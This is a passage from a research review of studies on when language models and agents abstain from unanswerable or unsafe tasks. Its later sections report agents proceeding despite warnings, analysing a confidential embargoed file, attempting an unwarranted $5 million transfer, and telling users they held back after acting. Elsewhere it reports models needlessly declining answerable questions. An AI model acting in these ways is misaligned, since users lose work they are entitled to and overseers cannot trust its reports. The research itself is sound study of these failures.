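Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found a higher share in Qwen3-4B. One of their problems asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but omits the opening rate. Models often write within a few sentences that this rate is missing, then assume one and give an exact price. A judge first read only the question and the reasoning, looking for an explicit diagnosis rather than mere hesitation, and the final answer was graded afterwards. Qwen3-4B diagnosed the flaw in nearly four out of five of the 404 unanswerable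 questions, and answered 42.7% of those anyway. These cases made up about 34% of all the questions and a little under two-thirds of the model's failures.

These audits covered only flawed questions, so they do not show how often the judge would find a "missing" fact in reasoning about a sound question. The judge could also see the question, so it might have recognized the flaw itself and credited a vague remark as noticing it. Before any correction for these problems, the share of knowing failures ranges from one-third to two-thirds, depending on the model and the questions.

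A model that notices a gap can sometimes fill it acceptably, provided it states its assumption. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for asking for the missing information, stating the condition its answer depends on, or abstaining. For the payphone problem, "If the opening rate was 25 cents a minute, the call cost $8" would be a useful reply, but "$8" alone is a failure because it doesn't state the assumption. Liu and colleagues' prompt forbade all assumptions, so even the conditional reply would have broken the instructions in that test.

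### What reasoning training does to abstention

The 24% average fall in abstention that *AbstentionBench* attributes to reasoning training comes from comparing two reasoning models, a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built on. Abstention fell even on math and science questions, which reasoning training is meant to help with. When s1.1 could reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

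This probably happens because training rewards correct final answers to solvable problems, which does little to teach models when to stop. In one series of models, with a version released after each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits the explanation but does not isolate the cause, since nobody reran that stage with unanswerable problems included.

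*AbstentionBench* also found that reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers. But when the judge counted uncertainty in the reasoning as abstention, it also recorded more abstentions on questions that did have answers. This was especially true of s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Doubt in such a model's reasoning may be merely stylistic, so it is weak evidence that the model has found a flaw in the question.

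Newer models show much the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary counterparts. The ordinary models were better at abstaining on flawed questions than at answering sound ones, and the reasoning models were worse at it, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. When the reasoning models identified the gap, they did so within about the first quarter of their reasoning. In a small comparison, 83 people recognized most flawed questions and spent about as long on them as on sound ones.

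In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test with images and instructions for robots, higher reasoning effort reduced abstention in GPT 5.4. The best model tested abstained on only 39% of tasks.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, the multiple-choice test on Arctic research, covers the most recent models in these studies. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one made the question unanswerable but raised abstention by only about 5 points on average. The increase was statistically clear for just two of the eight models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The models may simply not have known the findings, in which case they couldn't tell that the correct option was missing.

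### Answering a different question

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Answering the Wrong Question*, that when a model fails to abstain, it has usually replaced the user's question with a different one and answered that. On this account, the model that added a delivery charge was solving a problem in which the charge existed, rather than ignoring a gap it knew about.

Trace Inversion checks whether a model has substituted a different question for the one it was asked. The model first writes out its reasoning. Then, given only that reasoning, it reconstructs the question that the reasoning seems to answer. Three tests compare the reconstruction with the original question. One measures how similar the two sentences are. In another, the model compares their intent and context. The third uses a separate model to check whether the original supports the reconstruction.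 If at least two tests show a mismatch, the system abstains.

One question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer. When gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the question from its own reasoning, it wrote one about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which a stereotype can answer.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine datasets and scored each decision to answer or abstain as right or wrong, depending on whether the model's answer would have been correct. Their method beat five alternatives in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, with overall accuracy between 70% and 76%.

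This makes Trace Inversion a useful detector, but it doesn't show that models misread the questions. Suppose a model writes that the opening payphone rate is missing and then assumes 25 cents. The reconstructed question will probably include that rate, just as it would if the model had misread the question as giving it, so the method would flag both responses for the same reason. The method also did well on collections where every question has an answer, which suggests that it detects faulty reasoning in general as well as invented conditions.

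The two explanations fit different failures. Misreading is more plausible for the roughly half of flawed questions on which the models in Gu and colleagues' study never mentioned the gap. It can't explain a response that notes that a rate is missing and then supplies one, because the reasoning shows that the model read the question correctly before changing it.

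## Where the decision to answer is made inside the network

A model's written reasoning can show that the model detected a missing fact, but not how the network still produced an answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the network's internal computations. They conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because of a failure of control, not knowledge. On their account, the activations indicate that the question has no answer, but the parts of the network that push toward abstaining act too late and too weakly.

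### Features for familiar names

An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), identified one possible source of such a sign. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate patterns, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The best of these features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four categories.

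These features influence whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in a 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

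Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism. Features for declining are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of one he did not write. It declined once researchers had suppressed the familiarity features. The fault in this case was in the familiarity signal itself. His name triggered it even though the model lacked the answer, so a model that followed the signal perfectly would still have answered.

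### How a network arrives at its first word

Nguyen and colleagues study a later stage, where the network combines many influences into a decision. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, the network uses this total to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

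The experimenters collected 17 tokens that usually open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and the "I" of "I don't know". They counted every other token as opening an answer. The commit-abstain margin is then

margin = highest logit among answer-opening tokens − highest logit among abstention-opening tokens.

Suppose the top logits are 14.2 for "The", 13.1 for "In", 13.0 for "I" and 11.8 for "Unfortunately". The margin between "The" and "I" is 14.2 − 13.0 = 1.2, which is positive, so the model starts with "The" and answers.

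Because the logits come from a sum, the margin is also a sum, with one contribution from each head and MLP. In a toy network, it might break down like this:

| Part of the network | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.3 |
| Early MLP | +2.1 |
| Middle attention head | +1.4 |
| Late attention head | −0.9 |
| Late MLP | −1.7 |
| Total | +1.2 |

The two late parts push toward abstaining by 2.6, which is too little to cancel the 3.8 from the rest. If they were half as strong again, they would contribute −3.9, the margin would be −0.1, and the model would abstain. This is the kind of failure that Nguyen and colleagues describe. (The real networks have between about 300 and 1,600 heads and MLPs, and the breakdown is exact only if a rescaling step just before the logits is held fixed.)

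The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply in 97.6% of cases. The models always wrote their most probable token, so the sign shows which kind of first word they chose, and that word nearly always predicted whether the reply would be an answer or an abstention. Most of the exceptions began like an answer but ended as an abstention. The method can't be applied directly to models that reason in writing first, because their first word is a poor predictor of how the reply will end.

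### Errors in both directions

The experiment covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ has questions that nobody can answer, for example about future events. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue has questions that require several facts from different documents, one of which is missing in the unanswerable versions.

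The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 and a range of 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, so the models answered them. Averaging the detailed results shows that the models made the opposite error slightly more often, declining 29% of the answerable questions.

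| Benchmark | Mean AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

Weak pushes toward abstention can't explain the MuSiQue results, where the models abstained far too often by this standard. Llama 3.1 8B declined 74% of the answerable questions, although its margin ranked the questions well (AUROC 0.875). Some of these abstentions may have been sensible, because the labels record only whether a question has an answer, and the study didn't force the model to respond to test whether it could find that answer.

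### Finding the components that matter

Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) to find the heads and MLPs behind the decision. The method multiplies each component's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. The network's weights stay fixed while a program adjusts the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

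A gate can end up open just because its component makes no difference. The program therefore fits the gates twice more, first with a slight pressure to open them all and then with a slight pressure to close them all. The gate of an irrelevant component opens in the first fit and closes in the second. If a gate stays closed in the first fit or open in the second, its component matters.

The experimenters first narrowed each network to 72 to 87 candidate components. They then ran the procedure from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role in at least eight runs. These components, which they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up a median of 5.2% of all heads and MLPs. Their contributions alone gave the correct sign of the margin in 88.4% of cases. About half of all margins were positive, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A small part of the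 network therefore accounts for most of the decision, but it may not be the only such part. Nam and colleagues found that models contain several different sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

Nguyen and colleagues call a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier in the network. The experimenters also tracked the margin as it built up from layer to layer. It rose over the first 80% of the layers whether the model went on to abstain correctly or to answer an unanswerable question. It then fell sharply in the correct abstentions. In the wrong answers it kept rising until 90% of the way through, and the fall after that was too small to make it negative.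 (Ling and colleagues saw a similarly late shift toward "UNKNOWN" in Olmo.)

The two groups of components are closer together in the network than the paper's main text suggests. According to the text, all ten models have more than twice as many commitment-promoting components as abstention-promoting ones 60% to 70% of the way through the network, but the counts for individual models show this in only four. In Gemma 3 4B, the average abstention-promoting component comes later than the average commitment-promoting one by just 2% of the network's depth.

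### What the labels measure

A more serious problem is that the two labels don't describe which way a component pushes. The program keeps a gate open if the component raises the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, which tests whether the component helps to tell the two kinds of question apart. The table applies this rule to four imaginary components, the third of which is an example from Nguyen and colleagues.

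| Average contribution, answerable questions | Average contribution, unanswerable questions | Label under the rule | Helps to separate the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +0.5 | commitment-promoting | yes |
| 0 | −2.0 | commitment-promoting | yes |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | abstention-promoting | no |
| −1.5 | −0.3 | abstention-promoting | no |

The second component pushes toward abstaining on unanswerable questions and has no effect on other questions. This is the kind of correction that the account requires, but the rule labels it commitment-promoting. The fourth component also pushes toward abstaining, but mostly on the wrong questions. Nam and colleagues call the equivalent groups "facilitating" and "interfering", names that fit the rule better.

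With those names, the finding about position means that the components that help separate the questions tend to come somewhat earlier than the ones that hinder it. This doesn't show whether there is a late correction. The layer-by-layer totals are better evidence for one because they don't depend on the labels.

### Removing and amplifying components

Nguyen and colleagues tested the components' roles by ablation, which means removing their outputs. Ablating the commitment-promoting components flipped 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The AUROC of the margin fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when they ablated the same number of random components. They call the direction of the flips counterintuitive, since models should abstain more without components that promote commitment. The direction makes sense if this group includes the components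 that push toward abstaining when a question has no answer.

Across the ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components flipped an average of 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering, the expected direction, and 7.8% the other way. It hardly changed the AUROC. Two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, produced the imbalance. In the other eight, an average of 9.2% of decisions flipped to answering and 9.5% to abstaining.

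The experimenters also multiplied the components' outputs by up to three. This most directly tests the idea of a correct but weak warning, because strengthening such a warning should prevent many more wrong answers than it causes unnecessary abstentions.

| Condition | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
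| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Amplifying the components that promote abstention cut wrongful answers by 9.9 points but raised wrongful abstentions by 9.5. Moving the cut-off for answering would have much the same effect. Similarly, steering confidence in Gemma changed how often the model abstained far more than how well it chose when to abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the outputs of each group of components by 10 to 1,000. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated abstention on answerable questions. When they amplified the abstention-promoting components, the models still answered about 26% of the unanswerable questions. They infer that the abstention-promoting components are too weak to guarantee abstention on their own.

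A simpler explanation is that an extreme intervention scrambles the output. The method counts only 17 tokens as abstaining and every other token as answering, so the top token of a scrambled output would almost certainly count as an answer. Amplifying random components by the same factors would test this, but the experimenters report random controls only for the ablations.

### A small policy trained on the circuit

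Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide whether the model should answer. Its inputs were each circuit component's contribution to the margin and a few summary statistics. They trained it on half of the benchmark questions, each labelled answerable or unanswerable, and tested it on the other half.

The policy made the right decision on 81.4% of the questions, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin (69.2%). A policy trained on random components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, so the choice of components matters. HaMI, a probe trained on the model's full activations with the same labels, reached about 79%. Even a simple linear classifier on the circuit's contributions gained 10.6 points.

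The benefits differed sharply between benchmarks. The table's figures for unanswerable questions are derived from the accuracy and recall that Nguyen and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Right decisions, margin → policy | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 70.7% → 92.3% | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.5% → 74.5% | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
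| MuSiQue | 70.4% → 77.4% | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

On average, the policy reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions, but reduced answers to unanswerable questions only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from fewer unnecessary abstentions. On MuSiQue, the policy more than doubled the rate of the error that the study was designed to explain.

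### Control or knowledge?

Nguyen and colleagues define an unsupported commitment as answering despite signals that the question is unanswerable. But they measure it by counting every unanswerable question with a positive margin, without checking whether a signal was present in each case. They point out that an AUROC above 0.5 proves that the activations carry some information about answerability. That is true of the questions as a group, but the signal could still be strong on some questions and absent on others.

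A rough calculation shows how much of the failure a better cut-off could repair. Suppose that half the questions are answerable, and that the margins of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The best single cut-off is then right on a share of the questions equal to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.811 this is about 73%. The models' actual decisions were right on about 72% of the full set of questions. A new cut-off would help in particular cases, such as Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, but most of the errors occur because the margins of the two groups overlap. For those questions, the margin contains no usable warning that the model could have followed.

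The trained policy is the best evidence for a failure of control, because it shows that the components' separate contributions hold information that their sum, the margin, lacks. For example, contributions of +3 and −3 give the same total as +0.2 and −0.2, but a classifier that sees them separately can tell the two cases apart. If one of these patterns is typical of unanswerable questions, the network computes useful information and then loses it in the sum.

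But the policy, unlike the models, was trained on labelled examples from each benchmark, so it could have learned patterns specific to that benchmark as well as how to read the network. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), a trained classifier's performance dropped by 30.2% on datasets it had not seen in training. The performance of a simpler method, based on a single direction in the activations, dropped by only 7.4%.

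KUQ, where the policy gained most, is especially open to this objection. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier whose only input was which words a question contains. It separated the answerable from the unanswerable questions in their version of KUQ with an AUROC of 0.94. The answerable questions in KUQ come from collections of factual questions, while the unanswerable ones were written separately, so the two kinds differ in style. A policy trained on KUQ may have learned partly to recognize this difference.

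Nguyen and colleagues tested their policy on two benchmarks it had not trained on. It beat the margin for every model, by 6.9 points on average, with gains of about 9 points on SelfAware and 5 on HotpotQA. But SelfAware has the same flaw as KUQ. When Kamiński and colleagues trained their word-based classifier on either dataset, it separated the questions in the other with an AUROC of about 0.9. The smaller gain on HotpotQA is therefore better evidence that the policy learned something general.

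Style can't explain all of the probes' accuracy. Kamiński and colleagues built a version of MuSiQue in which each question appears twice, once with all the paragraphs it needs and once with a crucial paragraph replaced by a similar but useless one. The word-based classifier did no better than chance on it (0.48), while probes on the models' activations scored at least 0.44 higher. These models' activations clearly contain information about whether a passage supports an answer, but, as with the probes on reasoning models, the network may not use it.

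It is also unclear whether models have a single internal signal for "unanswerable". Probes trained on one set of flawed math problems worked on another, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97. Probes trained on SelfAware, whose questions have no known answer, were close to chance on one of those math sets. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that the questions' wording could predict, transfer improved in some models. They leave open whether the two kinds of question have separate representations.

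Some of the failures may not be failures. In the first of two cases that Nguyen and colleagues present in detail, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. KUQ labels this question unanswerable. The model replied that data sharing and patient engagement can help, which is a reasonable answer to the question as worded. The internal pattern fits the account well, since one MLP about two-thirds of the way through the network contributed +8.3 to a margin of +7.9, and later components did too little to offset it.

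In the second case, the passage says that many of the Labour party's key figures did not return to parliament after an election, and the question asks whose key figures did return. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The study counts this as a hallucination, although the reply corrects the question's false premise and overstates the passage only slightly. The internal pattern doesn't match the account either. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.2, which clearly favored abstaining, and the margin was positive only because the rest of the network added about 6.6.

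## Invented market data makes agents forecast the unpredictable

Nobody can yet know the answer to some questions, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Unlike a math problem that omits a number, these questions can't be settled today by supplying a missing fact. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, tests how language models handle such questions when they work as agents, which can use tools as well as reply. It concludes that models can recognize these questions as unpredictable, but answer many of them anyway once they see a professional-looking panel of data, even if every number on it is invented.

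The prompt presents the model as an analyst's assistant whose client wants to know whether a price will rise. The model can answer with a probability, call a web search that returns nothing about the future, or decline because the outcome is "genuinely unpredictable". Aggarwal treats declining as the only correct choice. The main test gave 12 models 40 stock-price cases, all dated after the models' training data ended. Each case appeared with different amounts of data.

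| What the model saw | Share answered |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

Technical indicators are statistics calculated from past prices and trading volumes, such as moving averages. The last row shows that the models' answers depended on whether the panel was about the right asset. The models also answered more often when they were given more indicators. When seven of the models were tested on cryptocurrency prices, they answered 0% of the questions with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

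### Most of the forecasts were close to 50%

Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment, regardless of the probability given. But a forecast of a 52% chance of a rise is hardly more useful to the client than no forecast. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the commitment rate with a full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. About 86% of the answers given with a full panel were therefore forecasts between 35% and 65%.

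The prompt's wording encouraged forecasts like these. Aggarwal asked for the model's "best directional probabilistic call" and stated no penalty for a poor one. In pilot runs, the effect shrank when the prompt mentioned that 50 meant a coin flip or included an explicit "unknowable" option, so Aggarwal left both out. Real clients seldom give such reminders, but the 54.0% comes from a single prompt, which Aggarwal chose partly because it showed the effect.

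The forecasts were also less accurate than saying 50% every time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The models' 257 forecasts with a full panel scored 0.281, compared with 0.250 for always saying 50%. The models tended to give higher probabilities when the price didn't rise than when it did (AUROC 0.346, where chance is 0.5). When they put the chance of a rise between 55% and 65%, the price rose only 35% of the time.

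If that result were dependable, a client could profit by betting against the models, and the prices would be predictable. Bad luck is a more likely explanation. The models mostly followed recent price trends and agreed with one another 90% of the time, and the trends in this sample happened to reverse. Twelve models making the same mistake on 40 cases, in a market where shares tend to move together, provide much less evidence than 257 independent forecasts would.

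### What the invented panels can show

For the fabrication test, Aggarwal used 24 combinations of asset and date and gave the same 12 models four versions of the panel. The most extreme version kept the asset's name but took everything else, including the current price, from an earlier date, and its numbers were consistent with one another.

| Panel | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Short panel, real data | 24.5% |
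| Full panel, real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators replaced | 38.3% |
| Full panel, everything but the name replaced | 36.8% |

Aggarwal describes the 24.5% as the rate with no panel, but that condition still included a short panel showing the price, its seven-day change, one momentum indicator and a measure of trading volume. The comparison therefore measures the effect of lengthening the panel, which raised the answer rate by about 13 percentage points.

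Aggarwal infers from the near-equal results for real and invented panels that models respond to how authoritative the data looks and not to the information in it. But the invented numbers were real values for the same asset on another day, so the models had no way to detect the swap and, on average, saw the same kinds of numbers in both conditions. Models that did use the information in the panels would probably have produced near-equal results too, so these results don't show that the models responded only to how the data looked.

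The argument that the panels contain no useful information rests on the theory that market prices quickly adjust to reflect anything past prices could reveal. Aggarwal also balanced the cases so that half the prices rose and half fell. This sets the success rate of blind guessing at 50%, but it doesn't prove that nobody could do better.

### Large differences between models

Three Claude models accounted for about three-quarters of the 13-point rise. Together they answered 1.4% of the questions with the short panel and 40.3% with the full one, whether the full panel was real or entirely invented. Most of the other models answered either almost always or never.

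Aggarwal also gave the 12 models new questions about cryptocurrency prices, sports results and rain ten days ahead. The last column of the table shows how often they answered these questions when shown the most data.

| Model | Short real panel | Full real panel | Six indicators replaced | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
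| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |

Opus and Haiku swapped places between the two tests, and Gemma went from answering nearly everything to answering less than a quarter. Aggarwal attributes such changes to the tests' use of different cases. Whatever the reason, neither test can show that a given model is generally prone to this failure or immune to it.

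Some of the new questions may be predictable. The weather panel included a rain probability from a set of computer forecasts, which have some skill even ten days ahead. A model that reads "24%" and answers 24% may be doing what it should, but the study counts this as a failure. Weather also showed the largest effect, as the share of questions answered rose from 9.1% to 55.7%. Aggarwal acknowledges the problem and treats cryptocurrency as the main test of whether the result carries over to other subjects. The rise for cryptocurrency was smaller, from 9.4% to 34.7%. The sports questions have a similar weakness, because favorites usually win, and Aggarwal had no outcomes to check either set against.

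### Did the models know?

Aggarwal tested whether models answer because they can't read the panel properly. The test used the same panels but asked questions that the data did settle, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models declined none of the 864 questions and made one error in 859 answers.

This rules out confusion about the numbers, but not a mistaken belief that the numbers predict prices. The models read the panel correctly, forecast when they saw relevant indicators, and declined when they had no data or data for the wrong asset, as a model with that belief would.

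Aggarwal's best evidence that the models do not mistakenly believe the outcome is predictable comes from instructing them to first judge whether the question was knowable and then act. Given a full panel of data, they called the outcome unpredictable 90% of the time. Across the no-data and full-panel conditions, they answered only 4 of the 910 questions they had called unpredictable (0.4%). With a full panel, the instruction cut the share of questions answered from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

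Asking whether an answer is knowable hints that it might not be, but the hint didn't make the models decline indiscriminately. They still answered the questions that the panel settled, so they evidently have the knowledge needed to recognize an unpredictable question.

It is less clear that the models had recognized a question as unpredictable when they answered without being asked to judge it. Aggarwal argues that they had already made the judgment but ignored it when deciding whether to answer. But once the models had stated a judgment, their decisions followed it almost perfectly. Judging by the figures, they answered nearly all the questions they did not label unpredictable. This is at least as consistent with the models not having considered predictability until the prompt raised it. In that case, they would differ from the reasoning models that wrote down what a math problem lacked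 and solved it anyway.

Aggarwal also points out that stated probabilities hardly changed as the data increased. Their average distance from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points, while the share of questions answered grew by 48 points. But models gave a probability only when they answered, so the 4.7 average covers just the few questions they answered without data. In the cryptocurrency test that varied the number of indicators, Aggarwal also asked models to estimate their own predictive edge. This estimate rose from 2.0 with no indicators to 14.1 with seven, so the data did affect how well the models said they could predict. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues likewise found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that tools such as web search make agents severely overconfident.

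The estimated edge still contained information that the models did not fully use in their decisions. In six open models, the estimate separated answerable from unpredictable questions with an AUROC of 0.887. The best cut-off on this estimate classified 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices, or 73.9% without the tool calls. The 83.7% figure is somewhat inflated because the cut-off was chosen on the same questions. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar gap between confidence and action in several kinds of task. Neither a model's strength nor its calibration fully explained the gap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes acted less consistently than much weaker models.

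### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases came with an impressive but useless panel. Each of these was paired with a case whose panel did settle the question, so the model could not succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel.

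The trained model answered none of the 40 stock cases, however much data it saw. With a sample this small, its true answer rate could be as high as 8.8%. When it saw two prices, it called the useless web search in 27 of the 40 cases instead of declining. The study compares it with the 12 larger models, not with the same small model before training, so it doesn't show how much the training changed the model's behavior.

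The model had not simply learned to decline questions about the future. In a separate test, it declined none of 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour. It declined all 54 unanswerable questions about the present, such as which number a covered die showed.

The training was less reliable when the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability. In Aggarwal's tests of eleven trained versions of the model, this prompt lowered accuracy on answerable questions to between 46% and 78%, from between 89% and 99% when the models could reason first. Most versions still rarely answered unpredictable questions, but many called the search tool instead of declining. One version, trained on a slightly smaller set of cases, answered all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions. Its probabilities were on average 18.5 points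 from 50%, further than those of the larger models.

Aggarwal concludes that the training works only when the format leaves room to reason. The model wrote some reasoning in all 528 replies under the two formats that asked for it, and in none of the 288 replies under the format that did not. However, the model answered none of the 40 stock cases, even though their format asks for the reasoning after the decision and the probability, too late to help the model decide. The format that did not ask for reasoning also came with different questions, which may account for part of the failure under that format.

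The late reasoning does help explain another error. The 40 stock cases also had versions that could be answered from the data, and the correct answer to 11 of these was yes. With a full panel, the model gave a probability of exactly 50% on nine of the 11. In one of these nine replies, it correctly reasoned that the price had risen and the answer was yes, but only after it had given the 50%.

The results for trained models also depended on which parser read their replies. A strict parser accepted only a line beginning "DECISION:", while a lenient one also accepted labels such as "RESPONSE:" and "VERDICT:". For some combinations of model and condition, the two parsers gave rates that differed by as much as 100 percentage points. The problem was mostly confined to one trained version that had switched to a different label. The strict parser couldn't read 13.2% of its replies, compared with 0.5%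 for the lenient one.

For the 12 larger models, both parsers failed on the same 2.2% of replies to the new questions. The study counts an unreadable reply as not answering, which can make a model look cautious. For example, Qwen3.7-plus had a rate of 0% in the fabrication test, but neither parser could read 75% of its replies.

### Agents that should not act

A forecast of 52% does little harm, but an agent that sends money or deletes files may do irreversible damage. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. This is a tighter control than Aggarwal's, whose answerable and unpredictable questions differed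 in wording and the kind of thinking they required.

Agents succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have declined. The main score counts a pair of tasks only if the agent handles both correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. If success on one task were unrelated to success on the other, the average would be about 0.806 × 0.591, or 48%. The actual average is close to that, so whether an agent can do a task is evidently a very poor guide to whether it knows when not to do it.

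| What agents did when they should have declined | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused or asked, without taking the action | 59.9% |
| Stopped without explaining why | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Acted, then told the user they had held back | 2.6% |

The second row is a failure only because the scoring requires an explanation. If stopping without one counted as success, the best score would rise to 74.7%. Some agents also avoided harm by accident. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account and failed only because the account held less than $5,000.

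In 74% of the failures on tasks where the warning appeared only in a tool's output, the agent had received the warning and proceeded anyway. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that in most of these failures the agent was aware of the warning but didn't comply, but an agent can receive a warning without noticing it. One task included location records that placed a user at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models they tested on it questioned the records, and some suggested that the user was in transit. The trip would require a speed of about 42 km/h, which is impossible on foot but ordinary by car, so the models may have missed the conflict or reasonably explained it away.

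Other cases leave less doubt. GPT-5.4 stated that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analyzed its contents for the user anyway.

A strict instruction to check each request and stop if anything was wrong raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the pairs from 40.1% to 62.9%, because that model had been far too ready to act. The same instruction lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, from 59.1% to 51.2%. Claude declined more of the tasks it should have declined, but its success rate on the tasks it should have completed fell from 76.1% to 56.4%.

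## Correctly formatted answers with the wrong content

Models often produce well-formed but wrong outputs. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models fill in data records. Some models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. Enforcing the structure doesn't correct the content. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested agents that take orders, gpt-oss-120b got the content right 83.0% of the time when only the prompt described the format, and 81.3% when software enforced it.

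Many correctly formatted answers are wrong because the model doesn't know the right one. To identify errors with another cause, an experimenter needs evidence that the model had the right content before it submitted the wrong content.

### Taking away the right option

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) asked each model ten-option math questions three times each and noted which ones it answered correctly every time. A model guessing at random would do this on about one question in a thousand. Then they deleted the correct option and allowed the model to reply ABSTAIN, so any letter it picked was correctly formatted but wrong.

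Deleting the official answer can leave another correct answer among the options. One question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and "15:60" remains after "1:04" is deleted. Kim and Jung removed 119 of the 1,237 questions because a correct option remained or the answer key was wrong.

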